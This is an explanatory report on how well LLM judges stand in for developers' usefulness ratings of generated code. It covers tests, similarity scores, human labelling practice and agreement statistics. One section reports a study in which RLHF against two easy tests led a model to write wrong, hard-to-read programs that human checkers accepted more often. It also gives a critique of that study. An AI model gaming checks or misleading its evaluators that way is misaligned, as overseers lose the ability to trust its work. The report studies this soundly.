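# LLM judges as stand-ins for human ratings of how useful generated code is

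## Why usefulness is rated by people, and why a model is asked to stand in for them

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade work, usually the output of another language model. For software, the judge reads a programming task and the code a model wrote for it, then returns a score or picks the better of two versions. The method spread because language models write code faster than developers can read it, and because no mechanical test can determine whether a developer could use the code, which is what teams most want to know. The judge's score serves as a proxy for the measure that matters, a developer's own rating of how useful the code is.

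*Automatic Generation of Benchmarks and Reliable LLM Judgment for Code Tasks* (Farchi, Froimovich and colleagues at IBM, 2024) defines generated code as useful when a developer will take it and use it in a program, possibly after a few minor corrections. One could measure this by releasing the tool and tracking which suggestions developers keep, but Farchi and colleagues object that this comes too late. A team wants to know whether the code is useful before release and again after every change to the underlying model, so it asks people to look at the output and say whether they would use it.

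Functional correctness is narrower than usefulness. It means that code does what the task specified, and developers usually check it by running tests. The two properties overlap a good deal, so people often measure one when they are discussing the other.

### What tests and similarity scores measure

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Researchers who compare code-writing models usually summarize the test results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's k solutions passes all the tests. Pass@1 is the share solved on the first try, which is closest to the situation of a programmer who sees a single suggestion in an editor.

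All this requires code that runs. Farchi and colleagues point out that a generated function often belongs to a codebase that is incomplete or unavailable, and that thorough test cases are hard to write for anything but simple tasks. Tests also cover only inputs that somebody thought of. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents searched for inputs that would break 20,375 submitted solutions to programming problems. One agent, Codex, found 589 buggy programs that the official tests had accepted, about 3% of the total, and five agents together found at least 906.

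Without tests, researchers fall back on comparing the text of the generated code with a reference solution. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words and symbols in the generated code also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. Edit similarity counts the single-character edits needed to turn the generated code into the reference, divides that by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracts the result from 1. Both scores depend on a good reference, and both can be high for code that resembles the reference but is wrong. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) describes a model that had to join the strings a, b and c into one. It wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and has a second b in place of c, but still got a BLEU score of 48 out of 100.

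Tests have the opposite fault. They treat all failures alike. Evtikhiev and Sokolov illustrate this with a request to remove the None values (Python's marker for "nothing here") from a dictionary `d`. One attempt reads

`print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`

and another attempt at the same request is simply `list(d.values())`. Both fail. But the line that builds a dictionary is nearly right: as printed it has one closing bracket too many, and its condition would throw out zeros and empty strings along with None. A developer can repair both faults in seconds. The line that builds a list keeps every None and loses all the keys, so there is nothing in it to repair. By the IBM definition the dictionary line is useful and the list is not, and a pass rate of zero for each hides the difference.

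### Code that fails its tests

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 professional programmers at a large technology company to rate the usefulness of generated code. Each participant worked through 12 short Python problems from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 hand-written problems with tests. For each problem, they saw a correct reference solution and the output of one of five code models, in random order. They first said whether the two snippets did the same thing, without knowing which came from a model. They were then told which snippet was generated and rated how useful it would be as a starting point, on a five-point scale from not wanting to see it at all to definitely accepting it. Finally, they estimated how much work it would take to fix.

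The researchers discarded three participants who were hasty and did worse than chance, which left 552 ratings of 290 generated solutions. Only 2 of the 77 solutions that passed their tests averaged below "somewhat useful", but raters found 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed at least somewhat useful. For example, one function for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests because it lacked a short absolute-value check.

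Ratings of usefulness closely followed the expected effort of repair, with a correlation of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their correlation with perceived correctness was 0.87. Correlations with the automatic measures were much lower, at about 0.6 for the test result, 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. When Dibia and colleagues added edit similarity to the test result and capped the sum at 1, the correlation rose to 0.70.

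The 42% figure should not be generalized far beyond its study. Dibia and colleagues chose problems so that tests and edit similarity disagreed in two thirds of the sample, compared with 30% of an ordinary sample from their largest model. One would expect failing code that closely resembles the reference to be more salvageable, so the true share was probably lower. Participants could also see a correct solution, which makes a repair easy to picture, and the models were early ones writing small, self-contained functions. Still, 90 cases out of 213 are far too many to attribute to careless rating, so a failed test is weak evidence that a developer has no use for the code.

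### Code that passes its tests

Passing tests was nearly enough to make those small functions useful, but it is not enough in real projects. Large software projects take in changes as pull requests, sets of edits that a maintainer (a developer responsible for the project) reads and then merges or sends back. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that grades each solution by running tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

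METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the reviewers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. Adjusted for that rate, the results suggest that roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score with this adjustment, and 35 points below it without. Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or did not solve the issue despite passing the tests.

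These were first attempts, with no chance to revise after a review, and METR notes that better prompting or feedback might fix much of what the maintainers disliked. Newer models may also do better. However, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap also varied by project. METR puts it at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation is due to the project and how much to the reviewer.

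Each of those human patches had already satisfied one maintainer, but only 68% satisfied the next. Yet reviewers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so much of the disagreement was about the last few details. A yes-or-no human label makes such small differences look larger.

Engineers at Google found the same gap with Passerine, a repair agent that made 20 attempts at each bug. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) reports that Passerine produced a test-passing patch for 68% of bugs that depended on the order in which tests ran, but people judged a patch valid for only 24% of them. The check for these bugs tried a single ordering, so a patch could pass without removing the dependence. The figures were 78% and 62% for bugs flagged by automatic memory and error checkers, and 25.6% and 17.9% for bugs reported by people. How well test results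 stand in for human judgment evidently depends on the kind of bug.

More tests would help with a case like that. Running the rest of a project's existing tests helps less than one might hope: in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and on average 82.7% of the patches that they caught this way had slipped past all the developers' tests. (Different behaviour is grounds for suspicion and does not prove a patch wrong.)

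Some objections to code, though, concern problems that no test of behaviour can detect. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to route all of a program's warnings through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but the task's grading criteria block the patch because it will break if anyone later changes where the new function sends its output. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, but the maintainer's objection is sound whether or not their rankings are reliable.

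Whether developers accept code depends partly on whether they think a person or an AI wrote it. Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they demand more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. The share who said they would block a change over remaining doubts rose from 19% for human authors to 44% for AI. These are self-reports and may differ from what people do, but they matter for anyone collecting human labels (ratings or preferences that people give). METR hid the source of each patch from its reviewers, while Dibia and colleagues disclosed it just before asking about usefulness. The same snippet could receive different labels under the two procedures.

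### What a judge takes in and gives back

Neither tests nor text comparison is enough alone, and people are slow to rate code. Dibia and colleagues found in pilot runs that a programmer could finish 12 problems within an hour, and they paid a $50 gift card for it, or about $4 a rating. Each rating covered a short function shown alongside the correct answer. Evtikhiev and Sokolov, who had developers grade snippets for their own study, used the outputs of 85 models, most of them artificial mixtures of a few real models' answers, on 472 problems. They note that if all 85 had been independent, people would have had to label more than 40,000 snippets, with at least three grades for each. At the pace and price of Dibia and colleagues' HumanEval study, this would take some 10,000 hours and cost half a million dollars. Rating would be faster for one-line snippets and much slower for pull requests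 in a large project.

A call to a judge takes seconds and usually costs cents. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of judges in software engineering, write the judge as a function:

E(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

On the left, T is the type of evaluation, such as a pointwise rating (a score for one piece of code) or a pairwise preference (a choice between two). C is the criteria, X is the code to be judged, and R is an optional reference, such as a solution known to work. On the right, Y is the score or choice. The optional outputs are an explanation (He and colleagues reuse the letter E for it) and feedback F on how to improve the code. In a typical prompt, printed in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), the model receives a problem, a candidate patch and a reference patch, and must give a score from 1 to 5 with a brief reason.

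A judge doesn't need to run code to rate it, so it can rate a fragment of a program whose other parts are missing, and its criteria can include readability or the amount of repair needed. Cognition's benchmark uses tests to check most behaviour and a judge to score each patch against written criteria for code quality.

He and colleagues also argue that LLM judges should produce output close to expert opinion, because developers have trained them on human feedback, and that they do not tire. The studies they review disagree on whether the output is close to expert opinion. A judge that does not tire will still repeat its mistakes, and a consistent mistake does not average out over 40,000 snippets.

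### From a rated sample to unread code

Usually, people rate a sample of generated code for usefulness. The judge rates the same code, called the validation sample, and the team measures how well the two sets of ratings agree. If the agreement looks good enough, the judge rates everything else, and the team treats its scores as though developers had given them.

That last step is an inference that depends on several conditions. The human ratings must record whether developers could use the code. The measure of agreement must be sensitive to the errors that would matter later. The code that nobody has read must resemble the sample in the ways that lead the judge to make mistakes.

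The numbers from Dibia and colleagues show how much a stand-in's agreement with programmers can depend on the code being rated. A very crude stand-in would call code useful exactly when it passes its tests. On the 290 solutions, it would have agreed with the programmers 198 times, or 68%, but it would have rated only 27% of the solutions useful, when the programmers rated 57% useful. If a stronger model wrote the code, so that 90% of solutions passed, and programmers rated passing and failing code as they did before, the same rule would reach 93% agreement. A team that validated the rule on such code and then applied it to a batch where every solution fails would get 58% agreement, and would report that none of the code was useful when programmers would find 42% of it useful.

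## How people label code, with and without training

Human labels depend on who gave them, what instructions those people had and how long they spent on each piece of code. Yet a team that validates a judge counts every disagreement with them as the judge's mistake. The grading study behind the BLEU examples above shows how much happens between a developer's opinion of a snippet and the single number recorded in a dataset.

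### From many opinions to one grade

Evtikhiev and Sokolov took their main tasks from CoNaLa, a collection of Python how-to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Nearly all of the questions can be answered in one line. Five models each answered 472 questions. The researchers mixed these answers with 500 reference answers and showed graders the 2,860 snippets one at a time, without revealing their sources.

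The introduction to their paper lists 12 graders, but the methods section lists 16, of whom three had used Python for less than two years and seven for four years or more. All were software engineering researchers whom the team recruited among colleagues and through Twitter. Graders could stop at any time. Each model-written snippet received an average of 4.49 grades, for a total of more than 10,000.

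The scale ran from 0 to 4:

- 0: the snippet is irrelevant to the problem.
- 1: it contains something relevant, but writing the solution from scratch would be easier.
- 2: it needs significant changes for its size, but is still useful.
- 3: it needs a slight change.
- 4: it solves the problem.

These grades are mostly estimates of repair work, which fits Dibia and colleagues' finding that usefulness and expected effort are closely linked. Where usefulness starts on the scale depends on the definition. A 2 is useful by the scale's own wording, but under the IBM definition, which allows only minor corrections, usefulness probably starts at 3. Anyone who turns such grades into yes-or-no labels has to pick a cut-off, and a judge with a different cut-off in its prompt will seem to make mistakes.

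Evtikhiev and Sokolov then merged the grades for each snippet using M-MSR (Matrix-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), rather than taking the average or the most common grade. Ma and Olshevsky (2020) introduced this algorithm in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*. It estimates how reliable each grader is, without needing any correct answers, and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

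It can do this because of a simple assumption about how people err. Each grader picks the correct category with some fixed probability p, and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. With M categories, define the grader's skill as

s = (Mp − 1) / (M − 1)

so that someone who is always right has a skill of 1 and someone who guesses has a skill of 0. Now take the rate at which two graders agree and rescale it with the same formula, putting the agreement rate in place of p. The expected result is the product of their two skills.

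Suppose there are five possible grades, and graders A and B agree on 50% of snippets, A and C on 35%, and B and C on 30%. The rescaled figures are 0.375, 0.1875 and 0.125. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's skill, 0.5625, so A's skill is 0.75 and A is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for B and 40% for C.

With more graders, skill can no longer be calculated exactly, because agreement rates are noisy and some pairs of graders share few snippets. M-MSR starts with a guess at everyone's skill and improves it in rounds. In each round, it estimates each grader's skill from their agreement with each of the others, discards the highest and lowest estimates, and averages the rest. This prevents a few careless or malicious graders from distorting the result. Each grader's vote then gets a weight of log((M − 1)p / (1 − p)),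 and the grade with the most total weight wins. In the example, A's vote has the same weight as B's and C's combined.

Ma and Olshevsky designed M-MSR for tasks with one correct answer and some dishonest workers, such as writers of fake reviews. Usefulness ratings don't fit that description well. M-MSR treats grades as unordered categories, so a 3 is as far from a 4 as a 0 is. If five equally reliable graders give a snippet 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0, the merged grade is 4, although three of the five thought it needed at least significant changes. The algorithm also treats agreement with other graders as evidence of skill, so a grader with unusual but defensible taste in code loses influence. The merged grade therefore reflects the majority's taste more than the range of opinion among developers.

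### Why single snippets were off limits

After merging the grades, Evtikhiev and Sokolov chose not to analyse single snippets. They cite Mathur and colleagues, who argued that in machine translation a stable score for one item takes at least 15 human assessments. The threshold may be different for code. But if individual grades typically differ from a snippet's true average by one point, the mean of 4.5 grades will typically be off by about half a point, and the mean of 15 by about a quarter. Half a point is a lot on a scale where one point separates "needs a slight change" from "needs significant changes". Averaging over 472 snippets reduces this error to about 0.02 points, so the grades are good enough to compare whole models.

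The human grades averaged 60 out of 100 for OpenAI's original Codex model of 2021 and 40 for the best of the older models, but both scored 33 on BLEU. The researchers then compared models in pairs, including the artificial mixtures described earlier. When two models' BLEU scores differed significantly by two to five points, BLEU and the human grades led to different conclusions in 15% of pairs. This fell to 12% for gaps of five to ten points and less than 1% for gaps above ten. The best measure overall was ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, but no measure reached 95% agreement with human judgment on these one-liners when the gap was under five points. These percentages apply to this collection of models. The researchers had used the human grades to build the mixtures, swapping a model's worst-rated snippets for better ones or the reverse, which made the mixtures more likely to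 differ in their human grades.

Teams usually validate a judge on single snippets, and few collect 15 grades for each. Suppose a judge always gave the grade that a large crowd of developers would settle on. With only four or five graders per snippet, it would still miss each label by about half a point and would seem worse than it is. A team can reduce the noise in its labels by hiring more graders or by making its current graders more consistent.

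### What training involves

The graders in this study could program, but the paper describes no preparation for the scale beyond the five descriptions, so this report counts them as untrained labellers. Training normally starts with written guidelines that define each grade and give rules for borderline cases. The labellers then rate a practice batch independently, compare their grades and argue about the differences. Whoever owns the guidelines adds rules for any cases they turn out not to cover. Once the real labelling begins, either a senior labeller settles the remaining disagreements alone or the labellers settle them by discussion.

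The line from the previous section that was meant to remove None values from a dictionary shows why graders need to argue. One developer might give it a 3, because correcting the bracket and the condition takes seconds. Another might give it a 2, because the faulty condition silently deletes zeros and a hurried user might never notice. Both understand the code, but they disagree about whether the grade should reflect only how much work the repair takes or also the risk that a user misses the fault. The five descriptions don't cover this. Graders would discover the disagreement in a practice round, and adding a sentence to the guidelines would settle it for them and for later graders.

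Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured the effect of better guidelines on agreement between labelers, using political texts rather than code. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published studies and had three people and 13 language models label 100 texts from each, with the same written instructions. In one task, people judged whether a passage from Cold War advice to American presidents concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The three people's agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, the same people's agreement on the same texts was nearly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

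Some of that gain may be due to familiarity, since the three labellers were the researchers themselves and had seen the texts before. But the wording itself evidently helped, because most of the recent models' labels also matched the labellers' more closely under the new instructions, and models retain nothing from a previous attempt. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

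Training can also raise agreement because people who discuss their differences develop shared habits, some of which never get written into the guidelines. An LLM judge that has only the written guidelines may then be scored lower for not following an unwritten convention. Nakamura and colleagues skipped practice rounds and discussion because these would have given people information that the models didn't have.

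Trained labellers can also agree on something wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu (2026) had three trained people and five language models tag 2,560 messages from teachers with a list of 72 categories. For a typical message, two people's sets of tags overlapped by 52%, and a person's and a model's by only 30%, so by the usual standard the models had done badly. An independent expert then compared 855 pairs of tag sets without knowing who had produced them, and preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time, no more than chance would explain. For several categories the expert sided with the models against the human consensus. There was only one expert, whose views might not be typical.

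### The IBM argument for doing without training

Farchi and colleagues at IBM considered using a team of developers trained to inspect and label code, but rejected the idea because it is labour-intensive and doesn't scale. Scale matters because language models are statistical, so validating anything built on them requires reasonably large datasets. They instead make the labelling easier by having a model generate small snippets for clearly defined tasks. They maintain that people can judge the usefulness of such snippets with high accuracy and no special training.

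They assert this from experience and report no comparison of trained and untrained labellers. A trained team might still scale if its only job is to label a validation sample and the judge does the rest. At the roughly $4 per rating that Dibia and colleagues paid, three ratings for each of 300 snippets would cost about $3,600, and training a handful of raters would not change the order of magnitude. The objection is stronger for a company like IBM, whose tools translate, write and summarize code in languages from Python to COBOL, because each combination of task and language needs its own guidelines and people who can apply them.

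A team that picks snippets because they are easy to label will validate its judge on easy snippets. Farchi and colleagues partly concede this, writing that some tasks also require labelled samples of realistic, large-scale business code before a final validation. So even if their argument is right, it covers only the early rounds of testing.

The word "untrained" is often used without distinguishing between a lack of programming skill, a lack of practice with the rating scale, and a lack of time to look at the code properly. Evtikhiev and Sokolov's graders had programming skill but no practice with the scale. Knowledge of the subject can also matter. For a second dataset, of Python classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone, two of the study's four graders first had to learn the rules from videos and manuals. A professional programmer who gets 30 seconds per snippet and a student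 who gets an hour are both "untrained", but there is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

### Experts, careful non-experts and crowd workers

Nakamura and colleagues made the most direct comparison of different kinds of labellers, again using political texts. For two of their 14 studies, they recruited five specialists who had doctorates and worked on the topic. The specialists labelled 20 texts per study: the ten on which the 13 models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The three researchers and crowd workers, who were members of the public recruited online, labelled the same texts. The researchers were doctoral students in political science without special knowledge of the topics, so they can stand for attentive non-experts. The table gives the share of identical labels.

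| Labellers | With each other, clear texts | With each other, contested texts | With the experts, clear texts | With the experts, contested texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 93% | 60% | – | – |
| Attentive non-experts | 93% | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% | 68% | 66% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% | 90% | 56% |

The labels were yes or no, so two people guessing at random would agree half the time. The experts did little better on the contested texts, where their agreement fell from 93% to 60%. The models' agreement fell from 99% to 57%, but this was expected because the researchers sorted the texts by how much the models agreed. The experts' drop is more informative because the sorting didn't depend on their labels. With so few texts and experts, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop this large is hard to explain by chance alone.

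This partly supports IBM's claim. On clear texts, careful people without special expertise gave the experts' answer nine times out of ten, without a practice round or discussion. But they were hardly novices, and they had written the instructions. Crowd workers with the same instructions matched the experts only 68% of the time on the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues expected crowd workers to do worse because they have less incentive to pay attention. Clear items may make expertise unnecessary, but only if the people labeling them are careful.

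The contested texts are a bigger problem for anyone validating a judge. If small, well-defined snippets resemble the clear texts, experts, careful non-experts and models will all agree about them, and a judge will pass validation easily. But the sample will contain few cases where the judge is likely to disagree with developers, or developers with each other. Going by the 60% figure, hiring experts wouldn't resolve those disagreements, but a clearer rule might, as it did for the Cold War advice.

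Expertise seems to matter more when what is being labelled is easy to overlook. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied chatbot replies to people in distress. One behaviour they looked for was endorsement, where a reply accepts the user's own account of who is to blame or intensifies the emotion behind it. Two clinically trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, but both marked the same 30 instances in 60 replies. Members of the public, using a simplified version of the same rubric, caught 18 of the 30 (60%) by majority vote, compared with 86% of the instances of comforting, which is much easier to see. Because both clinicians had marked all 30, the ones the public missed were probably not the most debatable.

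Code that looks tidy but fails on an empty list is somewhat like a reply that sounds kind but reinforces a grievance. The analogy is limited because people can run code to test it.

### Labelling programs without reading them

Running the code can make up for a complete lack of programming skill. For *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) recruited 11 university students who were not computer scientists and had never used SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They had to identify the correct query for a plain-English question, such as one asking for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog.

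The students never saw the queries. OpenAI's Codex model proposed up to 16 candidates for each question, and an algorithm then searched for a very small database on which the likeliest candidates would give different answers. For the question about pets, one wrong query returns every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the query, but easy to see in a database where Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, because the query returns "Alice" even though neither Alice has both. The students looked at such a database and picked the answer they thought was right from a list. Each choice raised the probability of the candidates that would have produced that answer, and after up to three choices per student, the likeliest candidate became the label.

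The students prepared by watching a 12-minute video. Individually, they picked the right answer 72% of the time. Their combined labels were correct for 75% of 240 questions, the same score as the database experts who originally labelled the dataset. Codex's first choice was correct for 59%. The experts' mistakes were often subtle. For a question about the youngest person, for example, their query returned a single name even if two people shared the lowest age.

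The tie between students and experts needs some qualification. Two of the researchers used the same tool to establish the correct answers, discussing each disagreement until they agreed, which may favour labels made in the same way. However, they kept the experts' query whenever a question was ambiguous, and the dataset's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. The experts also followed a convention of preferring short, plausible queries, so not all of their errors were oversights.

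The students labelled functional correctness, and the method doesn't extend to usefulness. Zhong and colleagues note that it can't choose between two correct programs by readability or efficiency. It also can't show that a wrong program is one word away from being correct. To estimate how much work a repair would take, a person has to read the code and know how to fix it.

### Programmers who run out of time

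Skill and practice together don't guarantee accurate labels. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience checked programs for competition-style problems. They did warm-up examples first, had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict. The problems were self-contained and fully described, much like the small, well-defined tasks that Farchi and colleagues recommend, but a good deal harder. The students' verdicts were still wrong 31% of the time.

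That was for programs from a model at an early stage of training. Wen and colleagues then trained it further with a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce output that people rate highly. They had too few human ratings of code to train on. In a pilot, the students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

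After this training, the model solved hardly any more problems, but students accepted its programs more often. The students' error rate rose from 31% to 46%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. This happened even though they spent slightly longer on each program than before, a little over nine of their ten minutes, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up on reading them and relied on tests, which the programs passed.

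In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up probably inflated the effect. About a third of the programming problems were too long for the model's input and were cut off at the end, which may have removed the instructions for the task. A tight limit on answer length may also have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. When Chandna and colleagues corrected similar faults in a question-answering version of the experiment, the model learned to answer correctly instead. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the human ratings.

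Their criticism of the size of the increase is convincing, and ordinary training may well produce less misleading code. But the criticism applies much less to the 31% error rate before the model's extra training. Practised programmers with ten minutes and a way to run the code got nearly a third of their verdicts wrong, so we can't assume that people without training will label even short programs with "high accuracy". Correctness is a stricter test than usefulness, though, and some of these errors might have changed a usefulness rating by only a point. The experiment also gives a reason to collect new labels when the model that writes the code changes, because the same people with the same instructions can become less accurate.

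Wen and colleagues checked how well their substitute reward, passing the two easiest tests, imitated the students. It predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did, and better than the full set of tests, which determined whether a program was correct. Judged by agreement with people, a check that ran only the two easiest tests would have seemed nearly as good as a human evaluator, even though it would have approved every wrong program that passed them.

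## How agreement between judge and people is measured

A single agreement figure can easily hide a serious fault, as it would have with the two-test check, and some measures of agreement hide more than others.

### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose developers and a judge each sort the same 100 snippets into useful and not useful.

| | Judge: useful | Judge: not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: useful | 74 | 6 | 80 |
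| People: not useful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of snippets with matching labels, here (74 + 10) / 100 = 84%. That is only four percentage points higher than the 80% a judge would get by calling every snippet useful.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

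Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random but kept their own shares of each label. People label 80% of the snippets useful and the judge labels 84% useful, so by chance they would agree on "useful" for 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2% of snippets and on "not useful" for 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2%. Expected agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.704, and κ = 0.136 / 0.296, or about 0.46. This puts the judge a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For the judge that labels every snippet "useful", expected and observed agreement are both 80%, so κ is 0.

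Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake, which sensitivity and specificity measure separately. Sensitivity is the share of snippets people found useful that the judge also calls useful, 74 / 80 = 0.925. Specificity is the share of snippets people rejected that the judge also rejects, 10 / 20 = 0.50. This judge therefore recognizes most of the useful code but also accepts half of the bad code. Its estimate that 84% of the code is useful is close to the true 80% only because the 10 snippets it wrongly accepts and the 6 it wrongly rejects partly cancel. At the same error rates, it would overestimate by more in a batch with a larger share of bad code.

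*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of figure for judges of functional correctness, with test results in place of human labels. On Java functions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the code that passed its tests and 50% of the code that failed, for a kappa of 0.21. On Python, it accepted only 46% of the passing code and 35% of the failing code, for a kappa of 0.10. The separate rates show that the judge accepted too much bad Java and rejected too much good Python. These errors call for different remedies, but the kappas alone show only that the judge was bad at Java and worse at Python.

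Kappa also depends on the share of snippets that are useful. If the judge in the table kept its sensitivity and specificity but moved to a batch where 95% of snippets were useful, its percent agreement would rise to 90% and its kappa would fall to 0.30. Nakamura and colleagues saw the same effect with their political texts. In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and people agreed with each other more than 85% of the time while their chance-corrected agreement stayed below 0.45. With only 100 texts, changing one label could move the coefficient a lot. Kappas from validation samples with different shares of useful code are therefore not comparable, and it is better to publish all four counts.

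### Grades on a scale

On a scale from 0 to 4, a 3 against a 4 is a quibble and a 0 against a 4 is a serious disagreement, but plain kappa treats them the same. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of grades between the two ratings, so a four-grade disagreement counts four times as much as a one-grade disagreement. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of that number, so the larger disagreement counts 16 times as much. Quadratic weights usually give a higher kappa when most disagreements are small, so a kappa for graded labels is hard to interpret unless the weights are stated.

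Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same form as kappa, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can weight disagreements for either unordered or ordered labels. It therefore suits data like Evtikhiev and Sokolov's, where different people graded different snippets. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all raters' labels pooled together, whereas kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies. For the 100 snippets, both are 0.46 to two decimal places. But the judge that labels everything "useful" gets an alpha of −0.11 instead of 0, because alpha also penalizes it for labeling more snippets useful than people do.

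The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers and divides up their variance:

ICC = V_snippets / (V_snippets + V_raters + V_rest)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences between snippets (V_snippets). The remaining variance comes from some raters being more lenient than others (V_raters) and from everything else (V_rest). If V_snippets is 1.0, V_raters is 0.2 and V_rest is 0.8, the ICC is 0.5. This version, ICC(2,1), describes a single rater's grades and counts differences in leniency as error. Another version leaves V_raters out of the total and would give 0.56 for the same data. For two raters and many snippets, ICC(2,1) is almost the same as quadratic weighted kappa.

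Correlations measure something looser. Pearson's r is high when the judge's scores (y) rise in a straight line with people's (x), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which is doubtful for usefulness grades. Spearman's ρ avoids the assumption by applying the same formula to ranks, with tied snippets sharing their average rank. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own output, uses Spearman's coefficient for this reason. Kendall's τ, also a rank correlation, is easier to interpret. Take every possible pair of snippets, count the pairs that both raters put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and calculate

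τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A Kendall's τ of 0.5 means that the judge and the human raters order 75% of the pairs of code samples the same way, if there are no ties. Ties are common on a five-point scale, so most software uses τ-b, which adjusts for them.

Agreement is simpler to measure for pairwise preferences. If the two versions appear in random order, a judge that guesses agrees with people half the time, so one can compare percent agreement directly with 50%.

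| Labels | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Kappa for two raters, alpha for more raters or missing labels, always with sensitivity and specificity |
| Ordered scale, when the grades must match | Weighted kappa, alpha with ordered penalties, or ICC if the steps are roughly equal |
| Ordered scale, when only the order matters | Spearman or Kendall |
| Pairwise preference | Percent agreement against 50%, or kappa if raters may declare a tie |

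### How a good figure can mislead

Suppose people grade four snippets 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the judge grades them 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three correlations are perfect, but none of the grades match. If a grade of 3 or more counts as useful, people accept one snippet and the judge accepts two. This judge can reliably pick the best of several solutions, but it overestimates how much of the code is useful.

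Correlation doesn't show whether a judge scores higher or lower than people on average, so studies should also report the average difference between their scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models scored on average 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did. Their Pearson correlations with people were poor (0.28 and 0.34), but those figures don't show that both judges were too generous, or that one was much more generous than the other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation with people of at least 0.80, but nine of those 36 fell short on kappa, which measures agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, also recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

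Correlation also depends on which snippets go into the calculation. For example, people might grade two solutions to an easy problem 3 and 4, while the judge grades them 4 and 3. They might grade two solutions to a hard problem 0 and 1, while the judge grades them 1 and 0. Across all four snippets, Pearson's r is 0.8, because the judge, like the people, gives higher grades to the easy problem's solutions. Within each problem r is −1, so anyone who used this judge to choose between two solutions to the same problem would always pick the worse one.

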